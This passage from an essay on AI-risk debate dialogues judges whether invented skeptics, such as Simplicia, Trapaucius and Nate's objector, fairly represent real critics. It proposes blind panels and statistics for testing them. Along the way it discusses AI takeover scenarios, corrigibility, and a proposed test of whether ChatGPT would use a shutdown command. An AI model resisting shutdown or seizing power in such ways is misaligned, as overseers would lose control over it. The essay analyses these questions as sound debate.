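Simplicia is harder to classify, since the reviewer quotes Davis as saying that she "isn't supposed to pass the ITT of anyone in particular". The reviewer concludes that Simplicia is Davis "in a Russian hat", and adds that real people like her are too busy doing AI research to argue in public.

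Davis partly agrees. In a later note on *The Standard Analogy*, he writes that he gave Simplicia, the less pessimistic speaker, a fool's name to make clear that he was exploring ideas and not staking his reputation on them. But he says that she mostly represents his own views in this dialogue, more than in the others. She therefore partly stands for a real person, who can say whether she speaks for him.

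Simplicia says it is plausible that the problem is more forgiving than Doomimir thinks. Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who favours pausing AI development, asked whether she considers that a sufficient reason to go ahead and build AGI, and whether any real person in the debate holds such a position. She comes close to answering the first question in the opening dialogue, when Doomimir asks if she would hand the future to an alien agency that merely behaved well in training, and whether she wants to roll those dice. She thinks for a few seconds and says "Yes?"

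Some real writers are more hopeful than Simplicia. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues with fair confidence that AI systems are already learning to do what people intend, and someone that confident has an obvious reason to go ahead. Simplicia makes only what she calls the "weak claim" that current methods aren't necessarily doomed, yet she is willing to gamble on them. Dai asked about that combination, so a confident optimist is not an example of it.

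A reply in the comments, written in Simplicia's voice, gives her a better reason. She accepts that a superintelligence will eventually achieve its goals and destroy other things as a side effect, but she thinks AI may do a lot of useful mental work before then, which would change what people should do now. One reader described this position as "not too far from my own". That is the closest anyone in these comments comes to recognising their own view in Simplicia's, though the reader was responding to the comment, not to the dialogue itself.

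### What Simplicia leaves out

Readers also criticized Simplicia's case. One wrote that she never addresses the source of the disagreement. Doomimir's confidence comes from a theory that any sufficiently advanced AI must be an agent that pursues some goal as effectively as it can. The reader thought Simplicia should have asked how well this theory fits real systems. The language models of the time were useful without behaving much like such agents, and RLHF had worked moderately well, so perhaps the theory was a poor guide to the systems people actually build. Simplicia uses these facts to defend training methods but largely doesn't challenge the theory itself.

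Another reader thought Simplicia had conceded too much in the first dialogue. She agrees that the superintelligence "at the end of time" will have a utility function, meaning that it will rank outcomes consistently and act to bring about those it ranks highest, and that its obedience should break down somewhere along the way. The reader objected that this follows only if the superintelligence is an agent. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, released in 2019, but the reader saw no sign that it was any more of an agent. Someone with this view would not have made Simplicia's concession, and would have rejected the captive alien at once for assuming that there is somebody behind the mask.

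Other commenters replied that ordinary human tasks often require some agency, and that companies would profit from building agents whether or not larger language models became agents themselves. Simplicia's concession may therefore have been reasonable, but it means that she doesn't represent this critic's view.

One reader answered the first dialogue by writing another, in which the believer in corrigible chatbots is named Simon Strawman. Simon presents the GPT-4 transcript as proof of corrigibility. The narrator answers that typing a sentence about shutting a system down does not shut it down, and that what matters is how a system able to act in the world would respond. Another reader called Simon's position too weak and proposed a stronger version, in which developers give ChatGPT a command that appears to delete it permanently, tell it to shut itself down, and see whether it uses the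 command. This steelman is especially useful because it replaces an argument about words with an experiment. The reader who wrote the dialogue had already predicted that a well-designed test on a system that plans in words would show some corrigibility, but doubted that such systems would matter much.

### Trapaucius and the fleshlings

Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety* in October 2025, with a note asking readers to treat it as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names echo those of two robots in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, argue about the soft-bodied creatures of a distant planet, who plainly represent humans. Trapaucius is sure that these "fleshlings" will be "korrigible", while Klurl thinks that certainty is unjustified.

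The allegory reverses the usual roles, with machines worrying about whether humans will obey. The table pairs each of Trapaucius's arguments with the closest real argument.

| What Trapaucius argues | What Klurl answers | Closest real argument |
|---|---|---|
| Korrigibility is the simplest and most natural way for a mind to think. | A great many other ways of thinking are possible. | AI learns what following instructions means from human writing, and later training points it at that behaviour. |
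| The fleshlings' behaviour fits korrigibility well enough. By Klurl's logic, the planets might stop obeying gravity and fly off into space. | Planets obey an exact law, and no equally simple law fits the past but predicts a different future. Nothing so exact describes the fleshlings. | Chatbots usually do as people ask, so their makers have probably trained them roughly as intended. |
| Some filter will shape the fleshlings, as one shaped mechanical life. | Filters exist, but they are not strong or narrow enough to pick out korrigibility alone. | Gradient descent doesn't choose a mind at random, but moves the network towards the behaviour developers reward. |
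| Reality is by default a safe and normal place. | When things have turned out normal, something in particular made them so. | People usually notice serious dangers and do something about them. |

The gap is largest in the first row. Barnett and colleagues say that the training process gives developers a good deal of control over an AI, while Trapaucius says that obedience comes naturally to minds, which would make training almost unnecessary. The third row is much closer to a real dispute. One reader called Klurl's answer about filters the best wording of the disagreement they had seen, but wanted numbers to support it. Without them, the reader complained, the journalist Ezra Klein could simply reply that the filter looked strong enough to him.

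Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had in mind a number of effective altruists who, he thought, had still not understood that training data leaves an AI's motives largely undetermined. In his account, they object that training gives the AI a reason to have the motives they want, and that gradient descent doesn't pick a mind at random. He had little hope of persuading the main proponents of these arguments, but thought he might rescue "the people they propagandize".

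That aim is narrower than answering every skeptic, and the objections he describes are close to ones real critics make. But if he wanted to reach people who had heard those critics, Trapaucius needed to sound like them, and most of the character's lines do not. Another reader doubted that so long a story would persuade anyone still unconvinced.

One reader jokingly replied to Yudkowsky that the story had left the reader's own motives undetermined, given the search space and biases "of the learning process that is me". Another pointed out that the parody could be turned around, since a worried person might equally be accused of thinking that training an AI on long tasks gives it a reason to develop the motives that person fears. Both remarks are partly fair. If training data doesn't settle what an AI will want, it doesn't show that the AI will want something terrible either. Yudkowsky usually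 answers that harmless goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and Simplicia uses clock arithmetic to try to show that counting possibilities this way can mislead.

### The reply Trapaucius missed

One reader thought Trapaucius gave up the argument about gravity too soon. He could have pointed out that the planets do not obey Newton's law exactly. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the law predicts, and physicists needed Einstein's theory to explain why. Yet the planets stay in orbit, and Newton's law is accurate enough for landing people on the Moon. Similarly, people who find Anthropic's model Claude fairly corrigible think training has found a good enough approximation of the intended motives, even if its makers haven't specified them exactly. They hope the approximation will last long enough to help humanity through a period of very rapid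 AI progress.

The reader called the comparison facile and expected that Klurl could find more differences between gravity and fleshlings. One is that physicists know Newton's law stops working at very high speeds and in very strong gravity, while nobody can say as precisely where a model's obedience would stop. Still, the missing reply would have moved the conversation from whether a mind is exactly korrigible to whether it is korrigible enough, which is the point Simplicia and Doomimir reached. The reader granted that the hope might be delusional, but didn't think the story showed why very well.

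### Does the plot cheat?

The robots reach the planet, and Trapaucius turns out to be wrong about the fleshlings. Klurl's guesses along the way are often strikingly right, because Yudkowsky took them from facts about humans. Two readers argued at length over whether this was fair.

The critic called it a misuse of the format and wrote a parody in which Twoicus worries that a machine producing random numbers will show 8,888,888,888 next. Oneicus says this is improbable and gives increasingly unhinged arguments. The machine then shows 8,888,888,888. Twoicus has refuted some silly arguments but never had any reason to expect that number. The critic thought Klurl was similar, because the story rewards him for very specific guesses without showing how he could have known.

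Yudkowsky's defender answered that Klurl offers those things as possibilities that Trapaucius has no right to rule out, not as predictions. Klurl even says at one point that it can be better to answer "I don't know". A single counterexample can refute someone who claims certainty, and using familiar facts about humans spares readers from imagining one.

The defender also distinguished misleading stories from fair ones. A story in which a character prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, because most people who pray do not win. It is fair enough to show a character taking a woodworking class and then building a table, because this often happens. Judging a plot therefore requires knowing how common such outcomes are in real life.

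This defence works better for Klurl's logic than for the story's effect on readers. Klurl only needs to show a possibility to answer Trapaucius's certainty, and the plot adds nothing to that argument. But readers also see Klurl proved right again and again, and may conclude that people who argue like him can foresee what AI will do. The defender admitted that some readers might think this and agreed that it would be bad. The critic suggested that Yudkowsky could have included near misses. If Klurl had been wrong about half of his guesses, he would have made the same case for humility without seeming able to predict the future.

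Neither of them thought much of Trapaucius. The critic said he wasn't defending the robot, whose arguments he called "pretty bad" on the whole.

The plot does support Trapaucius on one point. Another commenter noted that the robots' world had repeatedly survived new intelligences for a systematic reason, which also protected the robots from the fleshlings. So his argument that things generally turn out all right was better than it sounded. The commenter thought the nearest equivalent for us was that moderately competent people often prevent disasters. Others replied that the world is arguably more exposed to pandemics now than in 2019, despite the warning, and that humanity survived its past failures partly because it lacked the power to destroy itself. Real skeptics and worried people could have had this argument, but it took place in the comments because Trapaucius never makes his case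 that well.

### The aliens and their nests

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a much shorter conversation of this kind. Two birdlike aliens, whose species cares deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest, discuss whether intelligent creatures elsewhere would care too. One of them expects they would. Readers can see the mistake immediately, because humans are intelligent and don't care how many stones are in a nest.

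The trusting alien stands for anybody who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to share human values. The orthogonality thesis is the opposite claim, that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Some people do doubt the thesis, including some who worry about AI. Dai considers it plausible that some moral truths would guide any sufficiently intelligent mind, but doesn't want humanity to bet on it.

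*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes how the prominent researcher Davidad, who used to take the danger very seriously, came to support a more hopeful version. He came to think that current models are grasping a "natural abstraction of the Good" and would only become better by improving themselves. His published *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour includes the objection that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered what goodness is, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. The alien with the nest doesn't represent Davidad well, because his optimism rests on how particular models behave after learning from human writing, while the alien is generalising from its own instincts.

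The story applies even less to Simplicia, who accepts the orthogonality thesis. She thinks developers can give an AI decent goals by training it, but nobody trained the aliens in the story.

This is why the parable isn't evidence about AI. It shows that a mind could care about something we find pointless, but not that training on human writing is likely to produce such a mind. Davis makes a related complaint about MIRI's use of evolution in his note on *The Standard Analogy*. He thinks newcomers benefit from hearing the comparison at length, but that MIRI's recent messaging leaves out the important differences. For example, breeders select animals for the traits they want and can test how the animals turn out, whereas evolution never wanted anything.

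One worried reader had a similar reaction to the whole book. They found the usual counterarguments unpersuasive, but often because of further replies that the book left out or covered too briefly. They mentioned the argument that AI learns from a huge amount of writing about human values, so it might not be so surprising if it acquired those values. A defender of the book told a different critic that Yudkowsky and Soares had written it for the general public and that arguments between insiders belonged elsewhere.

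That defence works reasonably well for the nest story. Many newcomers to the subject assume that intelligence brings kindness, and a page or two about stones may be the quickest way to make them doubt it.

### Provisional verdicts

The table treats recognisability and strength separately, as before. It leaves out Klurl, who speaks for Yudkowsky's own side.

| Character | Reference group | Recognisable? | Strong? |
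|---|---|---|---|
| Doomimir | Yudkowsky and others who expect current methods to fail | Mostly, apart from his manners | Fairly strong, though he asserts some things he could have argued |
| Simplicia | No stated group, but often Davis himself | Partly, since Davis accepts her as a spokesman and one reader came close to doing so | Strong on how training works, weaker on the theory behind Doomimir's confidence |
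| Trapaucius | Effective altruists who trust training to produce the motives they want | Doubtful, because he mostly argues from what is natural for minds | Weak, with a better argument about filters |
| The trusting alien | People who think any intelligent mind will share our values | Probably, for newcomers, but not for Davidad | Weak |

All four verdicts rest on a handful of comments by people who chose to write them. Suppose 1,000 members of a reference group read a dialogue and 800 of them think the character representing them is fair. If 0.5% of the satisfied readers and 5% of the annoyed ones comment, there will be four compliments and ten complaints, and the character will look like a failure. The bias can also favor the character, because someone who finds Trapaucius ridiculous as a portrait of their views may stop reading early and never comment.

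The commenters also knew who had written each dialogue and which side the author was on, so they weren't judging blind as voters do in Caplan's test. Most had spent enough time on LessWrong to know the arguments already. Their comments are a poor guide to how many real skeptics would accept Trapaucius as one of their own, but are more useful for finding a missing argument, such as the reply about Newton, because anyone can check whether the character made it.

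## How can a reader check an invented skeptic?

One reader can check a good deal with only the dialogue and some writing by real skeptics:

1. Name the reference group. If the author doesn't, make a guess and write it down first, so that it can't shift later to suit the verdict.
2. For each claim the character makes, look for someone in that group who has made it in print. Note whether that person is a leading critic or a stray commenter, because somebody somewhere has written almost anything.
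3. List the main objections that people in the group make, and mark the ones the character never raises.
4. Find every place where the character agrees, changes the subject or goes quiet, and work out what a real skeptic would have said instead.
5. Look for endorsement, or for a complaint from somebody the character is supposed to represent.

### The check applied

The LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* is short enough to check in full. An unnamed objector asks why a superintelligent AI that didn't care about people would bother to kill them, and the author, whom readers call Nate, answers each question. In the comments, a reader named Paul explains what he would have argued. He thinks an AI takeover would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he finds Nate far too confident.

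| The objector | Nate's answer | Paul's view |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with nothing against us has no reason to go out of its way to kill us. | Living things contain energy that it could use for something else. | Killing us would add perhaps a billionth or a trillionth to its resources. |
| There is far more energy elsewhere. | It can take both, and if it encloses the sun to collect the energy, Earth will freeze. | Keeping Earth livable might delay it by about a month. |
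| It might leave us alone for some other reason. | People who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. | A powerful AI could guard against that for a tiny share of its resources. |
| We haven't killed all the cows, and we keep horses because we like them. | Horse numbers collapsed after the car arrived. The remaining horses live because people care about them, and nobody knows how to make an AI care about us. | People will pay for many things they hardly care about. |
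| Perhaps it will care about us a tiny bit. | That is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. | When sparing us costs so little, a tiny bit may be enough. |

The post gives few clues to the reference group, because the objector has no name, job or stated opinions. But Nate says in the comments that people who ask him this question are usually wondering why an AI wouldn't just leave us alone, trade with us or care about us in particular. So the objector represents newcomers, a group that doesn't include Paul.

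Newcomers seldom publish their views, so it is hard to match the skeptic's lines to sources. But the post says it is partly a response to another post, *We Don't Trade With Ants*, so a reader could start there.

The post omits several major objections. Its objector never doubts that an AI could become powerful enough to enclose the sun, so he doesn't represent Hanson or the forecasters who think killing everyone would be very hard. That limit is reasonable for a post about a single question, as long as nobody cites the post as an answer to skeptics in general.

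The objector makes the important concession in the last question, which begins "Ok, maybe my objection is", by dropping every earlier argument. Paul would not have dropped the argument that sparing humanity takes few resources, because his case depends on it. If sparing us takes a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI only has to value our survival slightly more than that billionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. The objector says that sparing us takes few resources and that the AI may care a little, but never combines the two points, so Nate can answer each separately.

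Paul did not endorse the objector. He complained that the post doesn't address whether an AI would care slightly about us, which he called "really the crux of the issue." Nate replied that he had only meant to cover the most basic point, and he added a line at the top limiting the post to an AI that is truly indifferent to us. Another commenter wasn't satisfied, because in parts of the post Nate does claim to answer someone who argues from how few resources an AI would give up by leaving us alive.

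Nate also had a better answer than any in the post. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expects such an AI to replace us with an improved copy. Paul could have replied to that, and they would then have been discussing their actual disagreement. The post's objector is a poor substitute for Paul. It may still represent newcomers well, but newcomers would have to confirm that.

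This check was easy because Paul had turned up. Without him, a reader would have had to guess what a real opponent would say at each concession. Asking real skeptics is safer, because a reader who guesses ends up inventing another skeptic.

### A blind panel

In the most useful version of the ideological Turing test, a panel of real skeptics reads pairs of short passages, one from a real skeptic and one from the invented skeptic. Each judge has to pick the invented one.

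In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), three lawyers did something similar with testimony, each comparing about fifty pairs of real and AI-simulated witness answers. For each pair, they read a summary of the case, the preceding exchange and the attorney's next four questions, then two sets of four replies in random order. A panel judging invented skeptics could read what the worried speaker has just said, then two possible replies, one real and one invented. The real replies would have to come from debates and interviews, since a paragraph from an essay would look out of place beside a line of conversation.

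The organisers need to set the rule for choosing passages before they look at any. Otherwise a hostile organiser could pick the character's silliest lines, or a friendly one could pick the best. For example, they might take every reply of 50 to 150 words in which the character gives a reason, and pair each with the reply closest in length on the same topic from a list of real debates.

An editor then removes names and other details that identify the source but aren't part of the speaker's view. In *Addressing some more common counterarguments*, a worried speaker called Alice answers a skeptic called Bob. One of Bob's objections is just "BUT CHINA!!!", and any judge would guess that an opponent wrote it. The editor could change it to "We can't stop, because China won't", which is how the author explains the objection, so that the panel could judge the argument. But the shouting is part of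 how the author portrays skeptics, and editing hides it. The organisers should therefore publish both versions, and could show the original to a second panel.

Recruiting the judges may be the hardest part. They should belong to the character's reference group and not have read the dialogue. An advertisement on LessWrong would mostly reach people who already argue in the forum's style. It would probably miss someone like the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of artificial general intelligence to going to a church service for someone else's faith. Paying for correct answers would give judges a reason to read carefully. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 746 partisans could earn a bonus of up to $4 for telling real political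 statements from fake ones.

The panel also needs a few easy pairs, because an invented skeptic can pass simply because the judges are careless. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, among the systems they tested. Judges took ELIZA for the human only 23% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. For a panel of skeptics, the equivalent might be a character who says that AI companies have never made a mistake. If the judges miss that one, a reader can't rely on their verdict on the other passages.

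The same design works for an invented believer in AI doom, with worried people as the judges.

### How many judgements are enough?

If 40 judges each read a different pair and all of them guess, about 20 will be right, and 28 or more will be right only about 0.8% of the time. A score of 28 is therefore good evidence that the character is recognisably fake.

A score of 24 is much less useful. Judges who were guessing would get at least that many right about 13% of the time. The detection rate in the sample is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the character might be indistinguishable from a real skeptic, or judges might be able to catch it three times in four. It would be wrong to announce a pass because the result "wasn't significant" or a failure because most judges caught the character.

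To tell a true detection rate of 60% from guessing, the organisers need about 150 judgements. This assumes that they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the judges are only guessing, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The usual approximation is

n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.50 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.10]² ≈ 152.

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong judgement is 0.50 when the true rate is 50% and 0.49 when it is 60%, and 0.10 is the gap between those rates. About 37 judgements are enough to expose a worse character that judges can catch 70% of the time.

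No finite panel can prove that the true rate of correct answers is exactly 50%, so the organisers have to decide how close is close enough. They could say beforehand that the character passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 60%. With 75 correct answers out of 150, the interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so the character would pass.

The rate can also fall well below 50%, which means judges can tell the passages apart but think the invented one is real. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so they were right in 27%. An invented skeptic with a similar result might be more typical of skeptics than the real people quoted beside it, or the organisers might have chosen unusual real passages.

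### One passage or many?

All these calculations assume independent judgements. If 150 people read the same pair of passages, a single mistake can reveal the invented one to nearly all of them, and the organisers learn very little about the rest of the character.

Statisticians measure the problem with a correlation, ρ, which describes how much more alike two judgements are when they concern the same pair. If each pair has m judges and there are N judgements in all, they are worth about

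N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table uses ρ = 0.2 as an illustration.

| Pairs | Judges per pair | Total judgements | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 39 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 107 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 |

With a single pair, even a million judges would provide no more information than 1/ρ, or five, independent judgements. Judgements by the same person are also likely to resemble each other, so fifty people who read three pairs each would provide somewhat less information than 150 people who read one each.

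Many invented skeptics have fewer than fifty speeches. If a character has only twelve, the panel can read them all, and its verdict then covers everything the character says. A different choice of real passages might still have changed the result. Judging how well the author writes skeptics in general would require several dialogues.

### Rating strength separately

A panel that picks out impostors is judging resemblance, so it needs a separate question to judge the strength of the arguments, such as "How hard would this be to answer?", rated from 1 to 7. Similarly, in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and separately said whether they agreed with it.

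The people who rate the strength of the passages should not be the ones who judged whether they were real, because a judge who has just decided that a passage is fake may mark it down for that reason. The raters should include worried readers who know the subject as well as skeptics, who may give high marks to anything on their side. The worried readers would have to answer the objections, so they can say which ones they would find difficult. If both groups rate the real skeptic's passage much higher than the character's, the author has chosen an easy opponent.

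### Can a language model write the skeptic?

An author who knows no skeptics may ask a language model to invent one. Models are very good at passing as people. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that role. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news written by six models from news written by humans.

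Passing as a human is different from passing as a believer. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, and they most often cited style, such as a typo, as the reason for their verdicts. A judge who took GPT-4.5 for a person did not learn whether it could explain Hanson's view of AI progress. A model could write a skeptic who sounds human but believes things no skeptic does, or it could state a skeptic's view correctly in prose that readers recognise as a machine's.

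That second possibility could make a panel's verdicts unreliable, because a judge might identify the machine's passage without considering the view it expresses. Of the three lawyers in *Reading Between The Lines*, the one most used to AI-generated text reached different verdicts from the others, perhaps because that lawyer could still spot traces of the machine. One solution is to have the same model reword the real skeptic's passage, so that both passages carry the same traces, and then ask the real skeptic to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

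Studies of how well models imitate people with particular opinions have found a good deal of caricature. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned real Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey into descriptions for models to act out, such as a strong Democrat who hated Donald Trump and liked wine tasting. The models then rated both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points wider than in the real people's answers. Every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans described Democrats in similarly negative terms.

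When the researchers deleted the lines about whom the person loved and hated, the gap shrank to its real size, but the simulated partisans still judged each other's characters just as harshly. Deleting the person's party as well softened those judgements but made the gap too small. No version matched all the real-world figures. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records people's opinions even on subjects they rarely think about, whereas the model treats every line of the description as something to act on all the time.

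An author who tells a model to play "a skeptic of AI risk" could easily run into the same problem. The model may produce a character who doubts everything the worried speaker says, and that character would not represent Kraus.

Giving a model more information about the people it imitates may not make the imitation more accurate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compared models' replies to political posts with those of the 1,186 real X users they were imitating. Some models received only a user's political leaning, while others received the user's profile and a sample of past posts. When imitating Republican users, DeepSeek took a Republican line in about 45% of its replies if it had only the leaning, and in 95% if it had the profile and posts. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The fuller information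 made the imitations more consistent, but also more partisan and abusive than the people they imitated. Right-leaning users were portrayed less favorably than left-leaning ones.

The exaggeration seems to get worse when a model has to argue. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave small models political characters to play and had them reply to posts from a debating forum. When they had to answer a counter-argument that had persuaded the original poster, they stuck more firmly to their assigned ideology and produced more extreme content. Another model did all the scoring, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the finding is relevant because a skeptic in a dialogue spends most of the time answering counter-arguments. Human authors often make the skeptic concede too soon, while a model without further guidance might write one who never concedes anything.

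The wording of the request matters too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing only the politically loaded terms in a question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with public weights, and in 4.2% for three closed models. The user's stated ideology also shifted the answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has no single underlying ideology, only different patterns of answers for different roles and instructions. An author who mentions being frightened of AI may therefore get a different skeptic from one who doesn't. A sensible check is to ask several times, in neutral words, and see which arguments keep coming up.

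Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists earlier studies with results ranging from positive to negative. One found GPT-3 useful for simulating how opinions are distributed across a population, while another found that newer models flattened the differences within groups. Most of this research concerns politics, and much of it used old or small models, though Michailidis and colleagues found much the same pattern in a more recent one, GPT-5.4 mini. AI risk divides people along different lines from party politics, so a current model might do better with Kraus than DeepSeek did with Republicans. An author can easily check by comparing what the model writes with what Kraus wrote.

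Models are safer as research assistants, because a suggestion that doesn't check out wastes only a few minutes. A reader can ask a model what Narayanan and Kapoor would say at the point where a character goes quiet, then look for that argument in their essays. If it is there, the dialogue has left out a real reply.

### Can a language model replace the panel?

Real skeptics are busy, and a model could judge 150 pairs in an afternoon. But the organisers want to know what skeptics would recognise, which the model can only estimate.

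Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested estimates of this kind in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They asked 23 models to judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was from the standpoint of a particular group, such as Black women, and compared the answers with those of members of the group. Describing the group in the prompt tended to move the models' judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minorities.

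The models could also miss disagreement within a group. In one example, four women rated how offensive an angry comment about abortion laws was. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A large Llama model told to answer as a woman gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the upper half of the scale. The study covers sex, age, race and education, not beliefs, but skeptics of AI risk disagree with each other at least as much. A model that gives nearly all its probability to one kind of skeptic would reject a real skeptic of another kind.

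AI companies have their own tests of political fairness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company's model should be able to pass Caplan's ideological Turing test, by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The test it reports instead compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests to argue for a Democratic health policy and for a Republican one. Another copy of Claude graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

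| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

No Democrats or Republicans judged whether the answers sounded like them, so a model that wrote equally long and fluent caricatures of both parties could score very well. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI had reported a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias in its tests than any of the company's previous models. A less biased model could still describe views in ways that the people who hold them wouldn't recognise.

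Anthropic checked its grader by having other models mark the same answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This shows that the models are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way if they learned the same misconceptions from the same writing. They can also make the mistakes a careless person would make. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

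Using a model as a judge poses a further difficulty for AI risk dialogues, because the companies that train the models have a stake in the argument. A model may be useful in a trial run to find passages with obvious giveaways before any human judge sees them, but its score should not be reported as the detection rate.

### What authors can do

Authors can avoid many of these problems by checking with an opponent before they publish. Good faith and careful reading are often not enough. When Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they thanked him for the effort but said on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that he mostly talked past them. He thought a central disagreement was whether AI would rapidly improve itself. They had barely mentioned this because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology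 and can't be removed by a better design.

They also complained about his answer to their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made humans perfect forecasters. But their essay has a section arguing that human ability depends on tools and training, and that biology doesn't set its limits. Alexander misjudged what mattered to them even though he was answering a published text, and a writer who invents the opponent's lines has even more chances to go wrong.

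An author who sends a draft to an opponent will learn more by asking "What would you say next?" each time the character concedes a point than by asking whether the character is fair. A polite opponent may just say yes when asked about fairness, but has to give an argument to say what comes next. The opponent should be free to change the skeptic's lines but not the worried speaker's, so that the author doesn't have to weaken their own case. For a composite character, it makes sense to ask several people from the reference group, since each can vouch only for themselves.

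If the author and the opponent can't agree on a line, the author can print the opponent's correction next to it. Nate did part of this when he added a note to the top of his post, but he left Paul's argument in the comments, where anyone who read only the post would miss it. He could have added a one-sentence footnote saying "Paul would not concede this, because sparing us would take so few resources."

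The two sides can also write together. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote a first draft from conversations with them. The others then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Where they disagree, the text gives each side's position in turn. For example, all of them think AI systems will soon match experts on most existing tests of ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such scores show how easily AI could take over the corresponding jobs.

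Joint writing is slow and needs a willing opponent, and people who must all approve a text may leave out whatever they can't settle. *Common Ground* consists mainly of agreements, but this is partly because some of its authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations, which they had held eight to ten times in the year before they wrote about Alexander's reply. Each side can ask straight away what the other means, and because they edit the conversation before publishing it, nobody needs to fear asking a stupid question. A dialogue could work the same way, with the worried author writing one speaker, a real skeptic writing the other, and both free to revise earlier lines after seeing the replies.

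Whichever method an author chooses, the published version should list who approved the skeptic's lines and when. In *Common Ground*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can. A year later he expected superintelligence in 2027, so a character based on *Common Ground* would already have been out of date.
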